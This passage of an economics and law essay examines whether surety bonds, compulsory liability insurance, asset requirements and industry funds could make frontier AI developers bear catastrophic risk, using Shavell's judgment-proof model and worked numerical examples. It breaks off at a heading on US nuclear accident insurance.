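# Safety bonds, compulsory insurance and proof of financial responsibility for AI developers

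## How bonds, compulsory insurance and proof of assets work

Financial assurance, or proof of financial responsibility, is evidence that an operator can pay for the harm or clean-up its activity may cause. Governments that require it ask for it before the activity starts. The operator may post a bond, buy insurance or show that it owns enough to pay. US law requires such proof for landfills, oil tankers, offshore rigs, underground fuel tanks, mines and nuclear power stations, among others (Boyd 2001, *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*). Some legal scholars now propose a similar requirement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It might make a developer show that it can pay for a catastrophe before one happens, without a regulator having to judge each model. Whether it could do so depends on which instruments the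 law accepts, because they differ in who assesses the risk and what happens if nobody will cover it.

### Externalities and liability

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who had no part in the decision to carry it out. Pollution is the usual example, and much of the danger from frontier AI has the same form. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) gives the case of a rogue model that attacks a company which is neither its developer nor its user. He argues that customers' demand for safe products does little for such a victim. A government can correct some externalities with a tax, such as a carbon price. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They treat liability as the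 nearest substitute, under which the developer pays afterwards in proportion to the harm that occurred.

Under negligence, the injured party has to prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Under either rule, payment comes due only after the harm, when the company may be bankrupt, dissolved or too small to pay (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof). Financial assurance is meant to secure the money before any harm occurs.

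### An everyday case: the car

Drivers in California must have proof of financial responsibility. California DMV's *Insurance Requirements* lists four acceptable kinds: a liability insurance policy, a $75,000 cash deposit with the state, a $75,000 surety bond, or a certificate of self-insurance. A driver who chooses a policy pays the insurer a premium for cover over a set period, and the insurer pays people the driver harms, up to the policy limit. The state requires limits of at least $30,000 for the injury or death of one person, $60,000 for the injury or death of more than one person, and $15,000 for property damage. The driver owes any amount above the limit. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays, and an exclusion is a kind of loss the insurer does not cover, such as damage the driver causes on purpose. If the state does not receive proof, it suspends the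 car's registration, and nobody may drive or park the car on a public road.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that policyholders take less care once someone else bears their losses. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) ties the size of this effect mainly to the policy limit, because policyholders have less to fear when the insurer will pay more. Insurers counter moral hazard with deductibles and premiums that rise with the risk. They also monitor their clients, make safety measures a condition of cover, reject claims from policyholders who broke the terms, and sometimes refuse to insure. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, holds that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

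### Bonds

A surety bond involves an operator, the state and a surety company. The operator owes the state a duty, such as closing a waste site safely. The surety promises to pay if the operator fails, and afterwards recovers what it can from the operator. The US Environmental Protection Agency accepts two versions for hazardous waste sites, according to its *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*. Under a payment bond, the surety puts the money into a standby trust fund, while under a performance bond it may do the work itself. A bank's letter of credit serves much the same purpose. With a cash deposit, the state or an independent institution holds the money from the start.

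A surety mostly assesses whether the operator is solvent, because it loses money only when the operator cannot pay. Boyd explains that the price of a bond therefore depends mainly on the chance of bankruptcy, and that sureties quote a simple percentage of the bond's amount. In a 1994 government study, the figure for environmental bonds was about 1 to 1.5 per cent. An insurer usually pays whether or not its client is solvent, so it has to care far more about how likely an accident is. A surety could write a modest bond for a rich AI developer after reading its accounts, without looking at a model. The surety would have an insurer's reasons to study the danger only if the bond covered an accident large enough to bankrupt the developer.

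An operator that cannot obtain a bond, or any accepted alternative, should not get permission to start. The sanction is weaker once a site exists. EPA recommends prompt enforcement against firms that can afford to comply, but for insolvent firms it suggests that regulators consider a schedule for obtaining financial assurance while the clean-up goes ahead.

Costanza and Perrings proposed a more ambitious version, the assurance bond, in *A flexible assurance bonding system* (1990). *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) explains how it would work. The operator pays directly for known damage. It also deposits a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage that might still follow in an interest-bearing escrow account. The operator gets portions back as it shows that the worst case has not happened or would be smaller than first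 thought. If damage does occur, the deposit pays for repair and possibly for compensation.

Costanza and Cornwell designed this bond for "true uncertainty". Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody knows the probability that a newly synthesised chemical will cause cancer. Setting the bond requires only an estimate of the worst case. They expected the cost to be minimal, since the operator loses only the difference between the interest on the deposit and what the money could have earned elsewhere. That looks optimistic for a fast-growing company with better uses for its capital. They answered the objection that bonds favour large firms by arguing that a firm unable to bear the financial responsibility should not pass the possible damage on to the public.

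Someone still has to set the worst-case figure and decide when the operator has shown enough to get money back. Costanza and Cornwell would have a quasi-judicial body settle disputes over refunds, using the latest independent science. For AI, that body would have to weigh evidence about the safety of particular systems, which the scheme was supposed to spare the state from doing. The default would differ, though, because the activity would continue and the money would stay locked up until the operator had shown enough.

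### Compulsory liability insurance

Under compulsory insurance, the insurer holds the money, which consists of its own capital and all its clients' premiums, and pays when an injured third party makes a valid claim. In Weil's proposal, the state would set the minimum cover that developers must carry and check that insurers follow solvency and conduct rules, but it would not need to judge which models are safe. The insurer would make that judgment from training compute, capability and safety evaluations, and how the developer deploys its models, and it would charge more where the evidence was thin. Policies would run from year to year and cover all the developer's operations, but a new frontier training run or a public release of model weights would reopen the terms. Insurers would have a reason to price risk accurately, since they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose clients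 if they charge too much.

The protection a policy provides depends heavily on its wording. Boyd distinguishes "claims-made" cover, which extends only to claims that reach the insurer during the policy period, from "occurrence" cover, which includes later claims if the cause occurred during that period. Insurers prefer claims-made cover because it limits what they may owe, but it can leave harm that surfaces years later uninsured. Regulators also have to check the exclusions, because a policy with a very high limit that excludes catastrophic misuse would satisfy a carelessly drafted mandate while defeating its purpose.

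An operator under a strict mandate has to stop or change what it does if no insurer will cover it. If a developer slows down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices, Weil sees that as a sign that the system works. However, a state can soften the mandate by offering another way to get insured. California directs drivers whom regular insurers turn away to an assigned-risk plan, so a refusal need not stop them from driving (California DMV, 2020). If an AI mandate included a similar plan, insurers would lose much of their power to halt an activity.

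### Asset tests and captives

An operator that self-insures keeps its money and shows the regulator its accounts. One of the two tests for hazardous waste sites requires a tangible net worth of more than $10 million and at least six times the estimated costs, an investment-grade credit rating, and sufficient assets in the United States. If the same multiple applied to AI, a developer would have to show $60 billion of tangible net worth to self-insure against a $10 billion harm. EPA also requires the firm to report again within 90 days of the end of each financial year. A parent company may guarantee its subsidiary's costs if the parent passes a similar test.

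When a firm self-insures by passing a financial test, no outsider with money at stake examines the danger. The government monitors the firm's balance sheet instead, and Boyd remarks that auditing corporate finances is not a traditional strength of environmental regulators. The firm also sets no assets aside, and Boyd quotes the US Coast Guard's warning that a self-insured firm's assets "can be dissipated without the Coast Guard's knowledge". A firm that fails the test must buy one of the other instruments, quite possibly when its finances make sureties and insurers least willing to sell.

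A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm or firms it covers. A pure captive has a single owner and covers only that owner. Captives issue policies and typically charge premiums that vary with risk, but they pay an owner's claims with the owner's money. Boyd finds that captives have many of the same monitoring problems as self-insurance. Trout would not let frontier AI developers use pure captives to meet any insurance mandate.

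### Industry funds

In an industry fund, operators share responsibility for each member's liabilities. The fund may collect contributions in advance, or members may keep their money and owe a payment after an accident, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. IMPEL's *A Practical Guidance on Financial Provision for Environmental Liabilities* records that European environmental regulators use the term for a fund that pays what a member cannot or will not pay.

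Whether anyone assesses the risk depends on how the fund raises its money. When US law began to require cover for underground fuel tanks, most states set up guarantee funds and financed them with gasoline taxes. Boyd notes that these taxes took no account of owners' safety records, so they gave owners no reason to reduce risk, and that the cheap public cover undercut private insurers, who would probably have monitored the tanks better. A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, has a stronger motive to assess risk because every member pays for the losses a careless member causes. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) expects that a mutual of frontier AI companies would enforce standards, peer-review incidents and pool safety research. But its members would also be competitors. If the law required companies to join before they could operate, members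 could reject a rival to keep it out of the market, or admit a dangerous firm to avoid being accused of doing so.

### How this differs from an approval regime

Under an approval regime, a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) uses this definition and proposes adapting the certification of aircraft designs to AI. A developer would need authorisation before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator and the developer would list requirements and plan an experiment for each one, and the developer could deploy the model only after meeting them all. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the licensing of drugs and nuclear reactors as further templates. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency,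 safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). The federal training permit reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) is still only a bill.

An insurer loses money if it misjudges safety evidence, while an official in an approval regime does not. The insurer also needs less agreement beforehand about what safety consists of. Weil and Arnold object that approval regimes depend on policymakers identifying the right precautions early, while best practice is still forming. Salvador counts writing a complete list of requirements among the main obstacles to his own scheme. An insurer only has to set a price at which it will provide cover, and it can charge a higher premium when it is in doubt, whereas an official has to say yes or no.

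However, an insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit, while an official can take account of deaths that no policy would cover. This seems to me the more important consideration for catastrophic risks, and Weil largely concedes it. He accepts that extreme and very improbable disasters will hardly affect the premium, and he would keep public oversight for them.

Approval places the burden of proof on the developer. An assurance bond does too, but the developer stands to lose money rather than permission. Insurance shifts the burden only partly. A developer that cannot show an insurer how its systems behave will pay more or go without cover, but after an accident the victim still has to prove the case. Cash deposits and letters of credit shift the burden when payment is due, because the regulator can draw on the funds quickly and the operator must then argue that it did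 not owe them. Ordinary surety bonds and asset tests mainly secure payment, and passing an asset test shows only that a firm has enough money.

### Why insurance needs liability behind it

The California working group's draft report on frontier AI suggested that incentives to insure might by themselves lead companies to bear the costs they impose on society. Weil and Arnold replied that these incentives would not be enough. A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes, so a company that expects to owe nothing has no reason to buy one. Making insurance compulsory does not help, because premiums stop tracking the risk if developers are kept from paying for the harm they do by gaps in the law, a statutory safe harbour, federal pre-emption of state law or under-enforcement.

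An insurer's expected claims are roughly the chance of an accident, times the chance that the developer has to pay for it, times the damages up to the policy limit. In a hypothetical case, an accident that would do $1 billion of harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and the policy limit is also $1 billion. If liability is certain, expected claims are $10 million a year. If a safe harbour cuts the chance of liability to one in ten, expected claims fall to $1 million. The accident is as likely as before, but the insurer would gain only a tenth as much from preventing it.

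The choice between negligence and strict liability also works through the premium. Under negligence, the premium reflects the carelessness that a victim could prove, which may be little when nobody has settled what careful AI development looks like. Trout therefore finds that no-fault liability combines best with insurance. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

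A bond can be forfeited without a court's finding of liability if a statute or permit defines what triggers forfeiture. This is fairly easy for a landfill, because the operator's duties to cap, replant and monitor the site are known in advance. A bond for a frontier AI developer would need a comparably definite list of events, and legislators would have to write it before most of those events had occurred.

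## What economic theory predicts when a firm cannot pay for the harm it may cause

A court can order a firm to pay $100 billion, but the victims cannot collect more than the firm has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment-proof" if it may be unable to pay everything it owes. Even a rich company is therefore judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. Its victims are not fully compensated, and the company has too little reason to prevent the accident.

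Governments probably require insurance and proof of assets mainly for the victims' sake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, grants this but points out that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. In an American survey he cites, victims received only 42 per cent of what defendants paid. He suggests that the best justification for these requirements may be how they change the behaviour of those who cause harm.

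### How limited assets change a firm's choices

In Shavell's model an injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, and bears its cost. Care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), though each extra unit lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the injurer minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets are at least as large as *h* faces exactly this sum and chooses correctly. An injurer with smaller assets, *y*, can lose only *y*, and so minimises a different sum:

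*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

An injurer that cannot pay for all the harm takes less care, because each reduction in the probability of an accident saves it less. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000. Care falls as assets fall, and in the 1986 version an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all.

Limited assets also distort a firm's decision about whether to take up an activity at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because the company itself can lose no more than $100 million. He notes that safety regulation does not fully fix this, since a company that obeys the rules still pays nothing for the risk that remains.

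The injurer also won't solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for liability he could otherwise escape. In the model, an injurer that cares only about average outcomes buys no cover, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. The firms that society most needs to be insured are therefore the least likely to buy insurance by choice.

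The model treats firms' assets as fixed, but firms can deliberately make themselves judgment-proof by reducing them. Boyd describes companies that avoid retaining earnings, shelter assets overseas, or sell their assets and dissolve before slow-developing harm is discovered.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm owns $10 billion and runs an activity with a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. That would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year (0.5 per cent of $100 billion), so the firm ought to adopt it. But the firm can lose only $10 billion, which means the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $50 million a year. The precaution costs four times that, so the firm does not adopt it, even if courts enforce strict liability perfectly.

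The activity itself costs the firm an expected $100 million a year in liability, while the expected harm is $1 billion. The firm will go ahead if the activity earns it $300 million a year, although on these figures the activity does more harm than good. (Shavell's model counts only the operator's gain. A firm whose work benefits people it cannot charge would have a better case for going ahead.)

Under strict liability, the $200 million precaution would pay for itself only if the firm owned at least $40 billion, because it lowers the chance of having to pay from 1 per cent to half a per cent, and half a per cent of $40 billion is $200 million. Under negligence, $20 billion would be enough, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing and the precaution therefore removes the whole 1 per cent chance. Shavell therefore finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence.

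That result assumes that the court knows what due care is and that the injurer can be sure of meeting the standard. It may also depend on whether care takes effort or money. Care is effort in Shavell's model, but MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care costs money. Trout recounts a related earlier observation by the economist Randolph Beard that a firm facing bankruptcy may spend freely on safety, because the victims would otherwise take the money. Shavell notes that this matters less when accidents are improbable. In the example the effect is negligible, because the chance of victims taking the money is only 1 per cent a year.

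Negligence has another drawback if insurers are expected to supervise firms. In Shavell's model, a firm that takes due care has no liability to insure, so its fair premium is zero. Trout prefers no-fault liability partly because insurers have sometimes helped their clients argue their way out of blame instead of preventing the loss.

### When compulsory insurance works

A government could require the firm to carry insurance. Suppose the policy pays first, the firm owes whatever is left, and the insurer charges a fair premium, equal to its expected claims. If the insurer can see that the firm has adopted the precaution, it will charge less. With $30 billion of cover, the precaution saves the firm $150 million a year in premiums and $50 million a year in expected losses from its own assets. These savings equal the precaution's $200 million cost, so it starts to pay for itself once required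 cover reaches $30 billion. The table shows the firm's annual savings at other levels of cover, ignoring the small effect of the premium on its assets.

| Required cover | Firm's yearly saving if the premium tracks care | Firm's yearly saving if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $30 billion | $200 million | $50 million |
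| $60 billion | $350 million | $50 million |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Nothing |

A mandate for $10 billion of cover would double the firm's incentive, but the firm still would not take the precaution, because the precaution would cost more than the incentive. A smaller mandate might lead the firm to take cheaper precautions.

The size of the requirement needed also depends on how the law treats the firm's own assets. Shavell (2005) studies a rule, found in most of the statutes he examined, that requires a party to show that its insurance and assets together reach a stated sum. If that sum were $30 billion, this firm would buy only about $20 billion of insurance, and the precaution would save it $150 million. The stated sum would have to be $40 billion. The requirement would also have to be $40 billion if the law capped the firm's liability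 at the policy limit, because its own $10 billion would then no longer be at risk.

Shavell assumes a competitive insurance industry with no administrative costs, so premiums equal expected claims. Real insurers have administrative costs and must also pay for the capital that backs a large policy, so they would charge more. A higher premium can still give the firm enough incentive to take care, as long as it falls by enough when the firm does so. But it could also prevent a worthwhile activity.

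Shavell finds that even fair premiums can keep individuals from worthwhile activities. Someone might value driving at more than the harm it is likely to cause but be unable to afford the premium, so the best coverage requirement for individuals may be less than the full harm. This objection is weaker for firms, because they can borrow against expected profits. Shavell concludes that full compulsory cover is desirable for firms that endanger third parties, provided that insurers can observe how much care the firms take.

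The conclusion is different when the people at risk are the firm's own customers. Customers who think a product is dangerous can pay less for it or refuse to buy it, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer. Shavell thinks financial responsibility requirements tend to do harm in such cases. The argument holds only if customers know something about the danger, and it does not cover strangers who never dealt with the firm.

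### When compulsory insurance backfires

If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has adopted the precaution, the premium is the same either way, so insurance does not raise the firm's saving from adopting it. At a 1 per cent risk, the premium for $30 billion of cover is $300 million, which leaves the firm $9.7 billion to lose and reduces the saving from $50 million to $48.5 million. Shavell calls this problem premium-related moral hazard. In ordinary moral hazard, cover relieves a firm of a loss it would otherwise have paid, but the firm in the example would lose everything in an accident with or without a $30 billion policy.

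Ordinary moral hazard appears only when cover exceeds $90 billion. The firm then owes less than its $10 billion after an accident, and with $100 billion of cover it owes nothing. In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover with no monitoring leads injurers to take no care. His example is a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, it might pay for better training and more frequent inspections to protect its $200 million. Once insured, it has no reason to pay for precautions the insurer cannot see.

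A richer firm has more incentive to take care, so compulsory insurance can reduce that incentive by more. A company with well over $100 billion would adopt the precaution without any mandate, because it bears the whole $500 million. If the law made it buy more than $60 billion of cover from an insurer that could not observe its care, it would bear less than $40 billion of the loss and would drop the precaution. The rule that Shavell studies avoids this problem by letting the company rely on its own assets. A law that required every firm to buy outside insurance would not avoid it unless insurers could observe how much care firms took.

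Insurance can improve the decision whether to run the activity even when the insurer monitors the firm badly. With $30 billion of cover, the firm in the example pays about $400 million a year in premium and expected losses, compared with $100 million when uninsured. It would therefore abandon an activity that earned it $300 million a year. It would still run one that earned more than about $400 million, and would be just as careless as before.

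Shavell assumes that an insurer may be able to observe care when the state cannot, perhaps because the insurer has more expertise. The case for insurance over direct regulation depends heavily on this assumption. An insurer can easily check whether a client has installed a device, but Shavell expects behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators, to be harder to check. The safety of an AI model also depends in large part on behaviour, such as how thoroughly the developer tests it and what staff do when a test goes badly.

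### Minimum assets compared with insurance

A government could instead exclude firms whose assets fall below a minimum. In the example, a minimum of $40 billion would exclude the $10 billion firm, and every remaining firm would have sufficient reason to adopt the precaution. The government would only have to monitor balance sheets.

The rule would also exclude firms that ought to operate. With the precaution in place, the activity costs society $700 million a year, including $200 million for the precaution and $500 million in expected harm. A firm with $10 billion that expected to earn $5 billion a year from the activity could cover that cost many times over, but the rule would exclude it because it could not pay for the accident itself. Shavell made this point in 1986 with the example of a chemical plant whose expected losses are about $100,000. If the law requires $2 million in assets,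 it excludes operators with less than that who would be willing to pay the $100,000.

In the 2005 model, a minimum asset requirement is worth imposing only if the average gain from the activity is less than the harm expected when nobody takes care. The best minimum is always lower than the full harm. Firms with assets just short of the full harm take almost the ideal level of care, so letting them operate adds little risk and allows worthwhile activity to go ahead.

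Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care operators take. Insurance makes poorer operators behave as if they had more to lose, whereas an asset requirement does not change the behaviour of the operators it admits. When insurers cannot observe care, either requirement may be better, and he gives an example of each case.

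In the example that favours insurance, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that does harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. An asset minimum must be at least 50 to deter the others, but that also excludes people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Full insurance costs 10, so anyone with assets of 10 can afford it, and only those who would gain 15 will want it.

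In the example that favours asset tests, care costs 2.49 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 per cent. People have assets of either 20 or 50. Care reduces the richer group's expected liability by 2.50, so they take it, but it reduces the poorer group's by only 1. An asset minimum of 50 excludes the poorer group, who would not take care. An insurance requirement strict enough to deter them would also force the richer group to buy cover, and after paying the premium that group would have too little left to lose for care to be worthwhile. Shavell had to set the cost of care within 0.01 of its benefit to the richer group to get this result. The example shows that insurance can be worse than an asset test, but it gives no reason to think that the premium effect is often large.

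Trout also reports that later theorists found asset requirements may work better when the injurer mainly controls how likely an accident is, while insurance may work better when the injurer mainly controls how severe it is.

Shavell also considers making someone else liable, such as a parent company or a lender. If a parent with another $30 billion shared the liability in the worked example, the two companies together would have $40 billion at stake, and the parent would have reason to insist on the precaution if it could check that the firm complied. The threat of prison can deter people whose companies have nothing left to lose, although punishment is costly for society. A government could also ban liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, apparently for fear that cover would weaken deterrence. In the example, a ban would only keep the firm's own $10 billion at risk.

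### Insurers as regulators

In Shavell's model, an insurer affects behaviour only through the terms of its policy. Real insurers can also inspect clients, write safety codes, pay for research or lobby for stricter regulation. Trout's December 2025 model is meant to show when such efforts reduce harm overall.

Trout begins with an ideal world in which liability leads every firm to take the right amount of care. He then adds distortions that cause firms to take too little care or, less often, too much. Next he adds insurance, which creates moral hazard that the insurer tries to contain. If firms take more care than they would have uninsured, he calls the difference a net regulatory effect.

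A firm that already takes the right amount of care can only become less careful once insured, and the insurer can at best reverse that change. The size of the distortions in a firm's incentives therefore limits how much insurance can help. How much it actually helps depends on the kind of client, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

The worked example suggests that moral hazard depends on how much of the loss the firm would have paid without cover, which qualifies Trout's view that it depends mainly on the policy limit. A $90 billion policy weakens the incentives of the $10 billion firm very little, because nearly all of that loss would have fallen on the victims. The same policy would seriously weaken the incentives of a company able to pay $100 billion. Poor monitoring is therefore a bigger worry with a rich firm than with a deeply judgment-proof one.

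Trout finds little evidence that the major frontier AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and he bases his case for insuring them largely on other distortions.

One of these is the race for market share. Safety research costs a lot before it produces results, and rivals can copy much of what a firm learns from it. A firm may also expect to earn more by being first to market than by being safe. Suppose that the precaution in the worked example also delayed a product, and the firm lost $1 billion of business to rivals. Even a company that bore the whole $100 billion loss would refuse the precaution, because the $500 million in avoided harm is less than the lost sales. Most of the $1 billion would not be a loss to society, because the rivals would gain it.

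Fair premiums would not help here because, as Trout acknowledges, they would leave the firm with the same trade-off as before. An insurer, which has no stake in which client wins, could help by doing the research itself or by requiring the precaution of every competitor it covers, so that none of them fell behind. But one insurer would have to cover most of the industry, or insurers would have to act together. Otherwise a rival insurer could offer cover without the condition, and the race would resume.

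Firms in an industry also share a reputation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt American nuclear power as a whole, and Trout expects that a comparable AI accident could devastate the whole AI sector. Each developer bears only part of that damage and so spends too little on preventing it. An insurer that covers several developers has a stake in more of the loss. Trout's best precedent is car insurance. American insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. A few large insurers could organise this far more easily than millions of drivers could, though Trout adds that such cooperation is rare.

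Overconfidence can distort a firm's choices even when it could pay for all the harm it might cause. If the managers of a company with more than $100 billion believe the risk of an accident is a tenth of its true size, they will value the precaution at $50 million, just as the judgment-proof firm does. An insurer with a better estimate would cut the premium for full cover by $500 million if the company adopted the precaution, and the managers would find that attractive even if they still underestimated the danger.

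It is less certain that insurers have better estimates of rare disasters. Trout points to their training in statistics and to the lessons they have learned from underpricing. When several insurers bid for a client, the one that most underestimates the risk tends to win, and those that survive learn to charge extra for uncertainty. European rules also require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 per cent confidence, equivalent to failing once in 200 years. Trout expects insurers to scrutinise clients with the same discipline. They may not apply it to the worst AI risks, though, because a disaster with less than a one in 200 chance of happening in a given year can fall outside the capital calculation.

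Trout's list also includes expected government bailouts, which reduce what a firm thinks it can lose, and managers who will have left before a rare accident happens. Premiums make the firm pay some of that distant cost now. But underwriters can be short-sighted too, and may sell cheap policies now and leave the claims to their successors.

The effect of financial distress is more contested. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms want to survive in order to earn future profits. If the main threat to a firm is a large liability, it may take more care than it should. If the main threat is poor sales, it cuts safety spending below the level its limited assets alone would lead to. Evans and Gilpatric favour minimum asset requirements over insurance for such firms. Trout answers that a higher minimum does not make a struggling firm richer and only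 brings it closer to closure. He is right about firms that cannot raise more money. If a firm can raise it, a higher minimum would put new capital from its owners at risk, which is part of the requirement's purpose.

Trout's model is deliberately qualitative, and most industries probably suffer from at least one of the distortions he lists. It is therefore much easier to show that insurers could improve safety than that they would. He expects the largest effect where accidents are catastrophic and the victims are third parties, because customers cannot discipline the firm and managers are most prone to neglect the risk. He limits the claim to accidents because a firm cannot insure itself against harm it does on purpose.

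### Bonds for dangers without a track record

Shavell and Trout both rely on someone being able to estimate a probability, but a new technology may have no past accidents on which to base the estimate. The economist Charles Perrings proposed a bond for such cases in 1989, in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*. He built on older plans for a refundable charge on materials, which, like a bottle deposit, rewards people for disposing of waste safely.

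Perrings's *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* considers activities so novel that nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes. Society will learn about the harm as it occurs, which may be too late to avoid what he calls a "Thalidomide-type" surprise. A company has little reason to look for such harm in advance, since others would bear much of it, so Perrings wanted a charge that would give it an incentive to do so.

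To set the bond, the authority calculates the expected loss from the familiar aspects of an activity, as an insurer would. For the novel aspects, it adds the largest loss that anyone can reasonably conjecture, however improbable. In the worked example, a known 1 per cent risk of a $100 billion loss would count as $1 billion a year in expected harm. If nobody knew the probability, the authority would count the full $100 billion. Perrings defends this by arguing that society is risk-averse. He says a society that enjoyed risk would look at the largest conjectured gain instead.

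As in Costanza and Cornwell's version, the authority lowers the bond when research rules out some of the danger. The company has an incentive to fund that research because leaving money on deposit is costly. If its capital costs 12 per cent and the deposit earns 4 per cent, a $10 billion bond costs it the 8-point difference, or $800 million a year. If research led the authority to return half the money, the company would save $400 million a year, so a $1 billion study would pay for itself in two and a half years.

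A bond can also reward precautions if the authority refunds some of it when a firm takes them. A bond that stayed the same whatever the firm did would secure payment by stopping the $10 billion firm in the worked example from hiding its money, but it would not make the firm any safer. Even if the firm deposited everything it owned, it would have no more to lose in an accident than before, so the precaution would still save it only $50 million in expected losses. The remaining $150 million has to come from a refund. At an 8-point gap, the authority would have to release about $1.9 billion in return for the precaution.

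The refund rule shifts the burden of proof to the company. If evidence is missing, the company's money stays on deposit, whereas under ordinary liability the company would keep it. Ignorance therefore costs the company money instead of protecting it. Costanza and Perrings hoped this would lead companies to investigate the true costs of their activities and invent cleaner methods, with less legal conflict and less official interference in how firms work.

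A company gains from results that shrink the bond and loses from results that reveal a danger nobody had thought of, so it has reason to choose reassuring studies and keep alarming ones quiet. The authority would therefore need access to unfavourable results and some ability to judge research the company designed. Perrings also accepted that some surprises would remain. He thought that where an activity's effects would appear only long after it ended, research might reveal nothing in time and a fixed bond might be reasonable.

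### What the critics of bonds object to

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) drew on labour economics to examine environmental bonds in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*. Labour economists had long asked why few employers make workers post a bond that they forfeit if they shirk, since in theory such bonds should work well. The explanations involve liquidity constraints, legal restrictions and moral hazard, and all three also apply to a company that posts a bond with the state. The argument was published in *Ecological Economics* as *The Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Herriges, Shogren and Govindasamy, 1993).

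The most obvious problem with a bond is liquidity, because a company, like a worker, may not have the money to post one. In the worked example, a bond covering the full worst case would be $100 billion, ten times what the firm owns. It would act as a minimum asset requirement equal to the full harm, and Shavell's best minimum is always lower than that.

The deposit would be expensive even for a company that had the money. If the gap in returns is 8 percentage points, a $100 billion bond costs $8 billion a year, while the expected harm is $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. A worst-case bond costs more than the expected harm whenever the yearly chance of the accident is smaller than the gap in returns, which here means any accident less likely than 8 per cent a year. Insurers can provide this cover at lower cost because the same capital can back many separate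 risks, as long as the accidents are unlikely to happen together.

Perrings could reply that the comparison assumes a known probability, and that he designed the bond for cases where there is none. That reply is strong when an activity is new, but weaker if years pass without an accident and the authority still holds the full amount because nobody can prove that the worst case is impossible. Such proof may never exist for a general-purpose AI model, because a developer can show that a model passed certain tests, but not that no user will ever find a way to do great harm with it. For a bond to be workable, the authority would have to reduce it on evidence well short of proof.

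Legal restrictions matter most when the state wants to keep the money. A company about to lose $10 billion will contest whether the harm occurred, whether the company caused it, and whether the sum is a fair estimate of the damage or a penalty that the courts should refuse to enforce. The bond was meant to spare the public a dispute over proof, but that dispute can return when the state tries to claim the bond. Shogren and colleagues take farm runoff as their main case. Many farms drain into one river, so an inspector who finds pollution downstream may be unable to tell which farm it came from. An attack carried out with the help of several AI models would raise the same difficulty.

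The moral hazard in this objection lies with whoever holds the bond. An employer who can keep a worker's deposit by alleging that the worker shirked has a motive to do so. A government that keeps forfeited bonds has a similar motive to find that a company broke a condition, or to delay refunds by asking for another study. A company that foresees this will treat part of the deposit as lost from the start, which weakens its incentive to take care because good conduct won't recover that part. Having an independent trustee hold the bond would reduce the temptation, as would paying forfeited money to victims instead of the treasury.

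## What nuclear accident insurance has done since 1957

Theory does not settle whether insurers can monitor a dangerous industry closely enough to make it safer. The longest-running case is American nuclear power. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor operators to carry insurance for harm to the public and has limited how much they can owe. After the one serious American accident, evacuees received money within days. It is much harder to show that insurance made reactors safer, because a government regulator licensed and inspected the same plants throughout.

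### Why the industry wanted a law first

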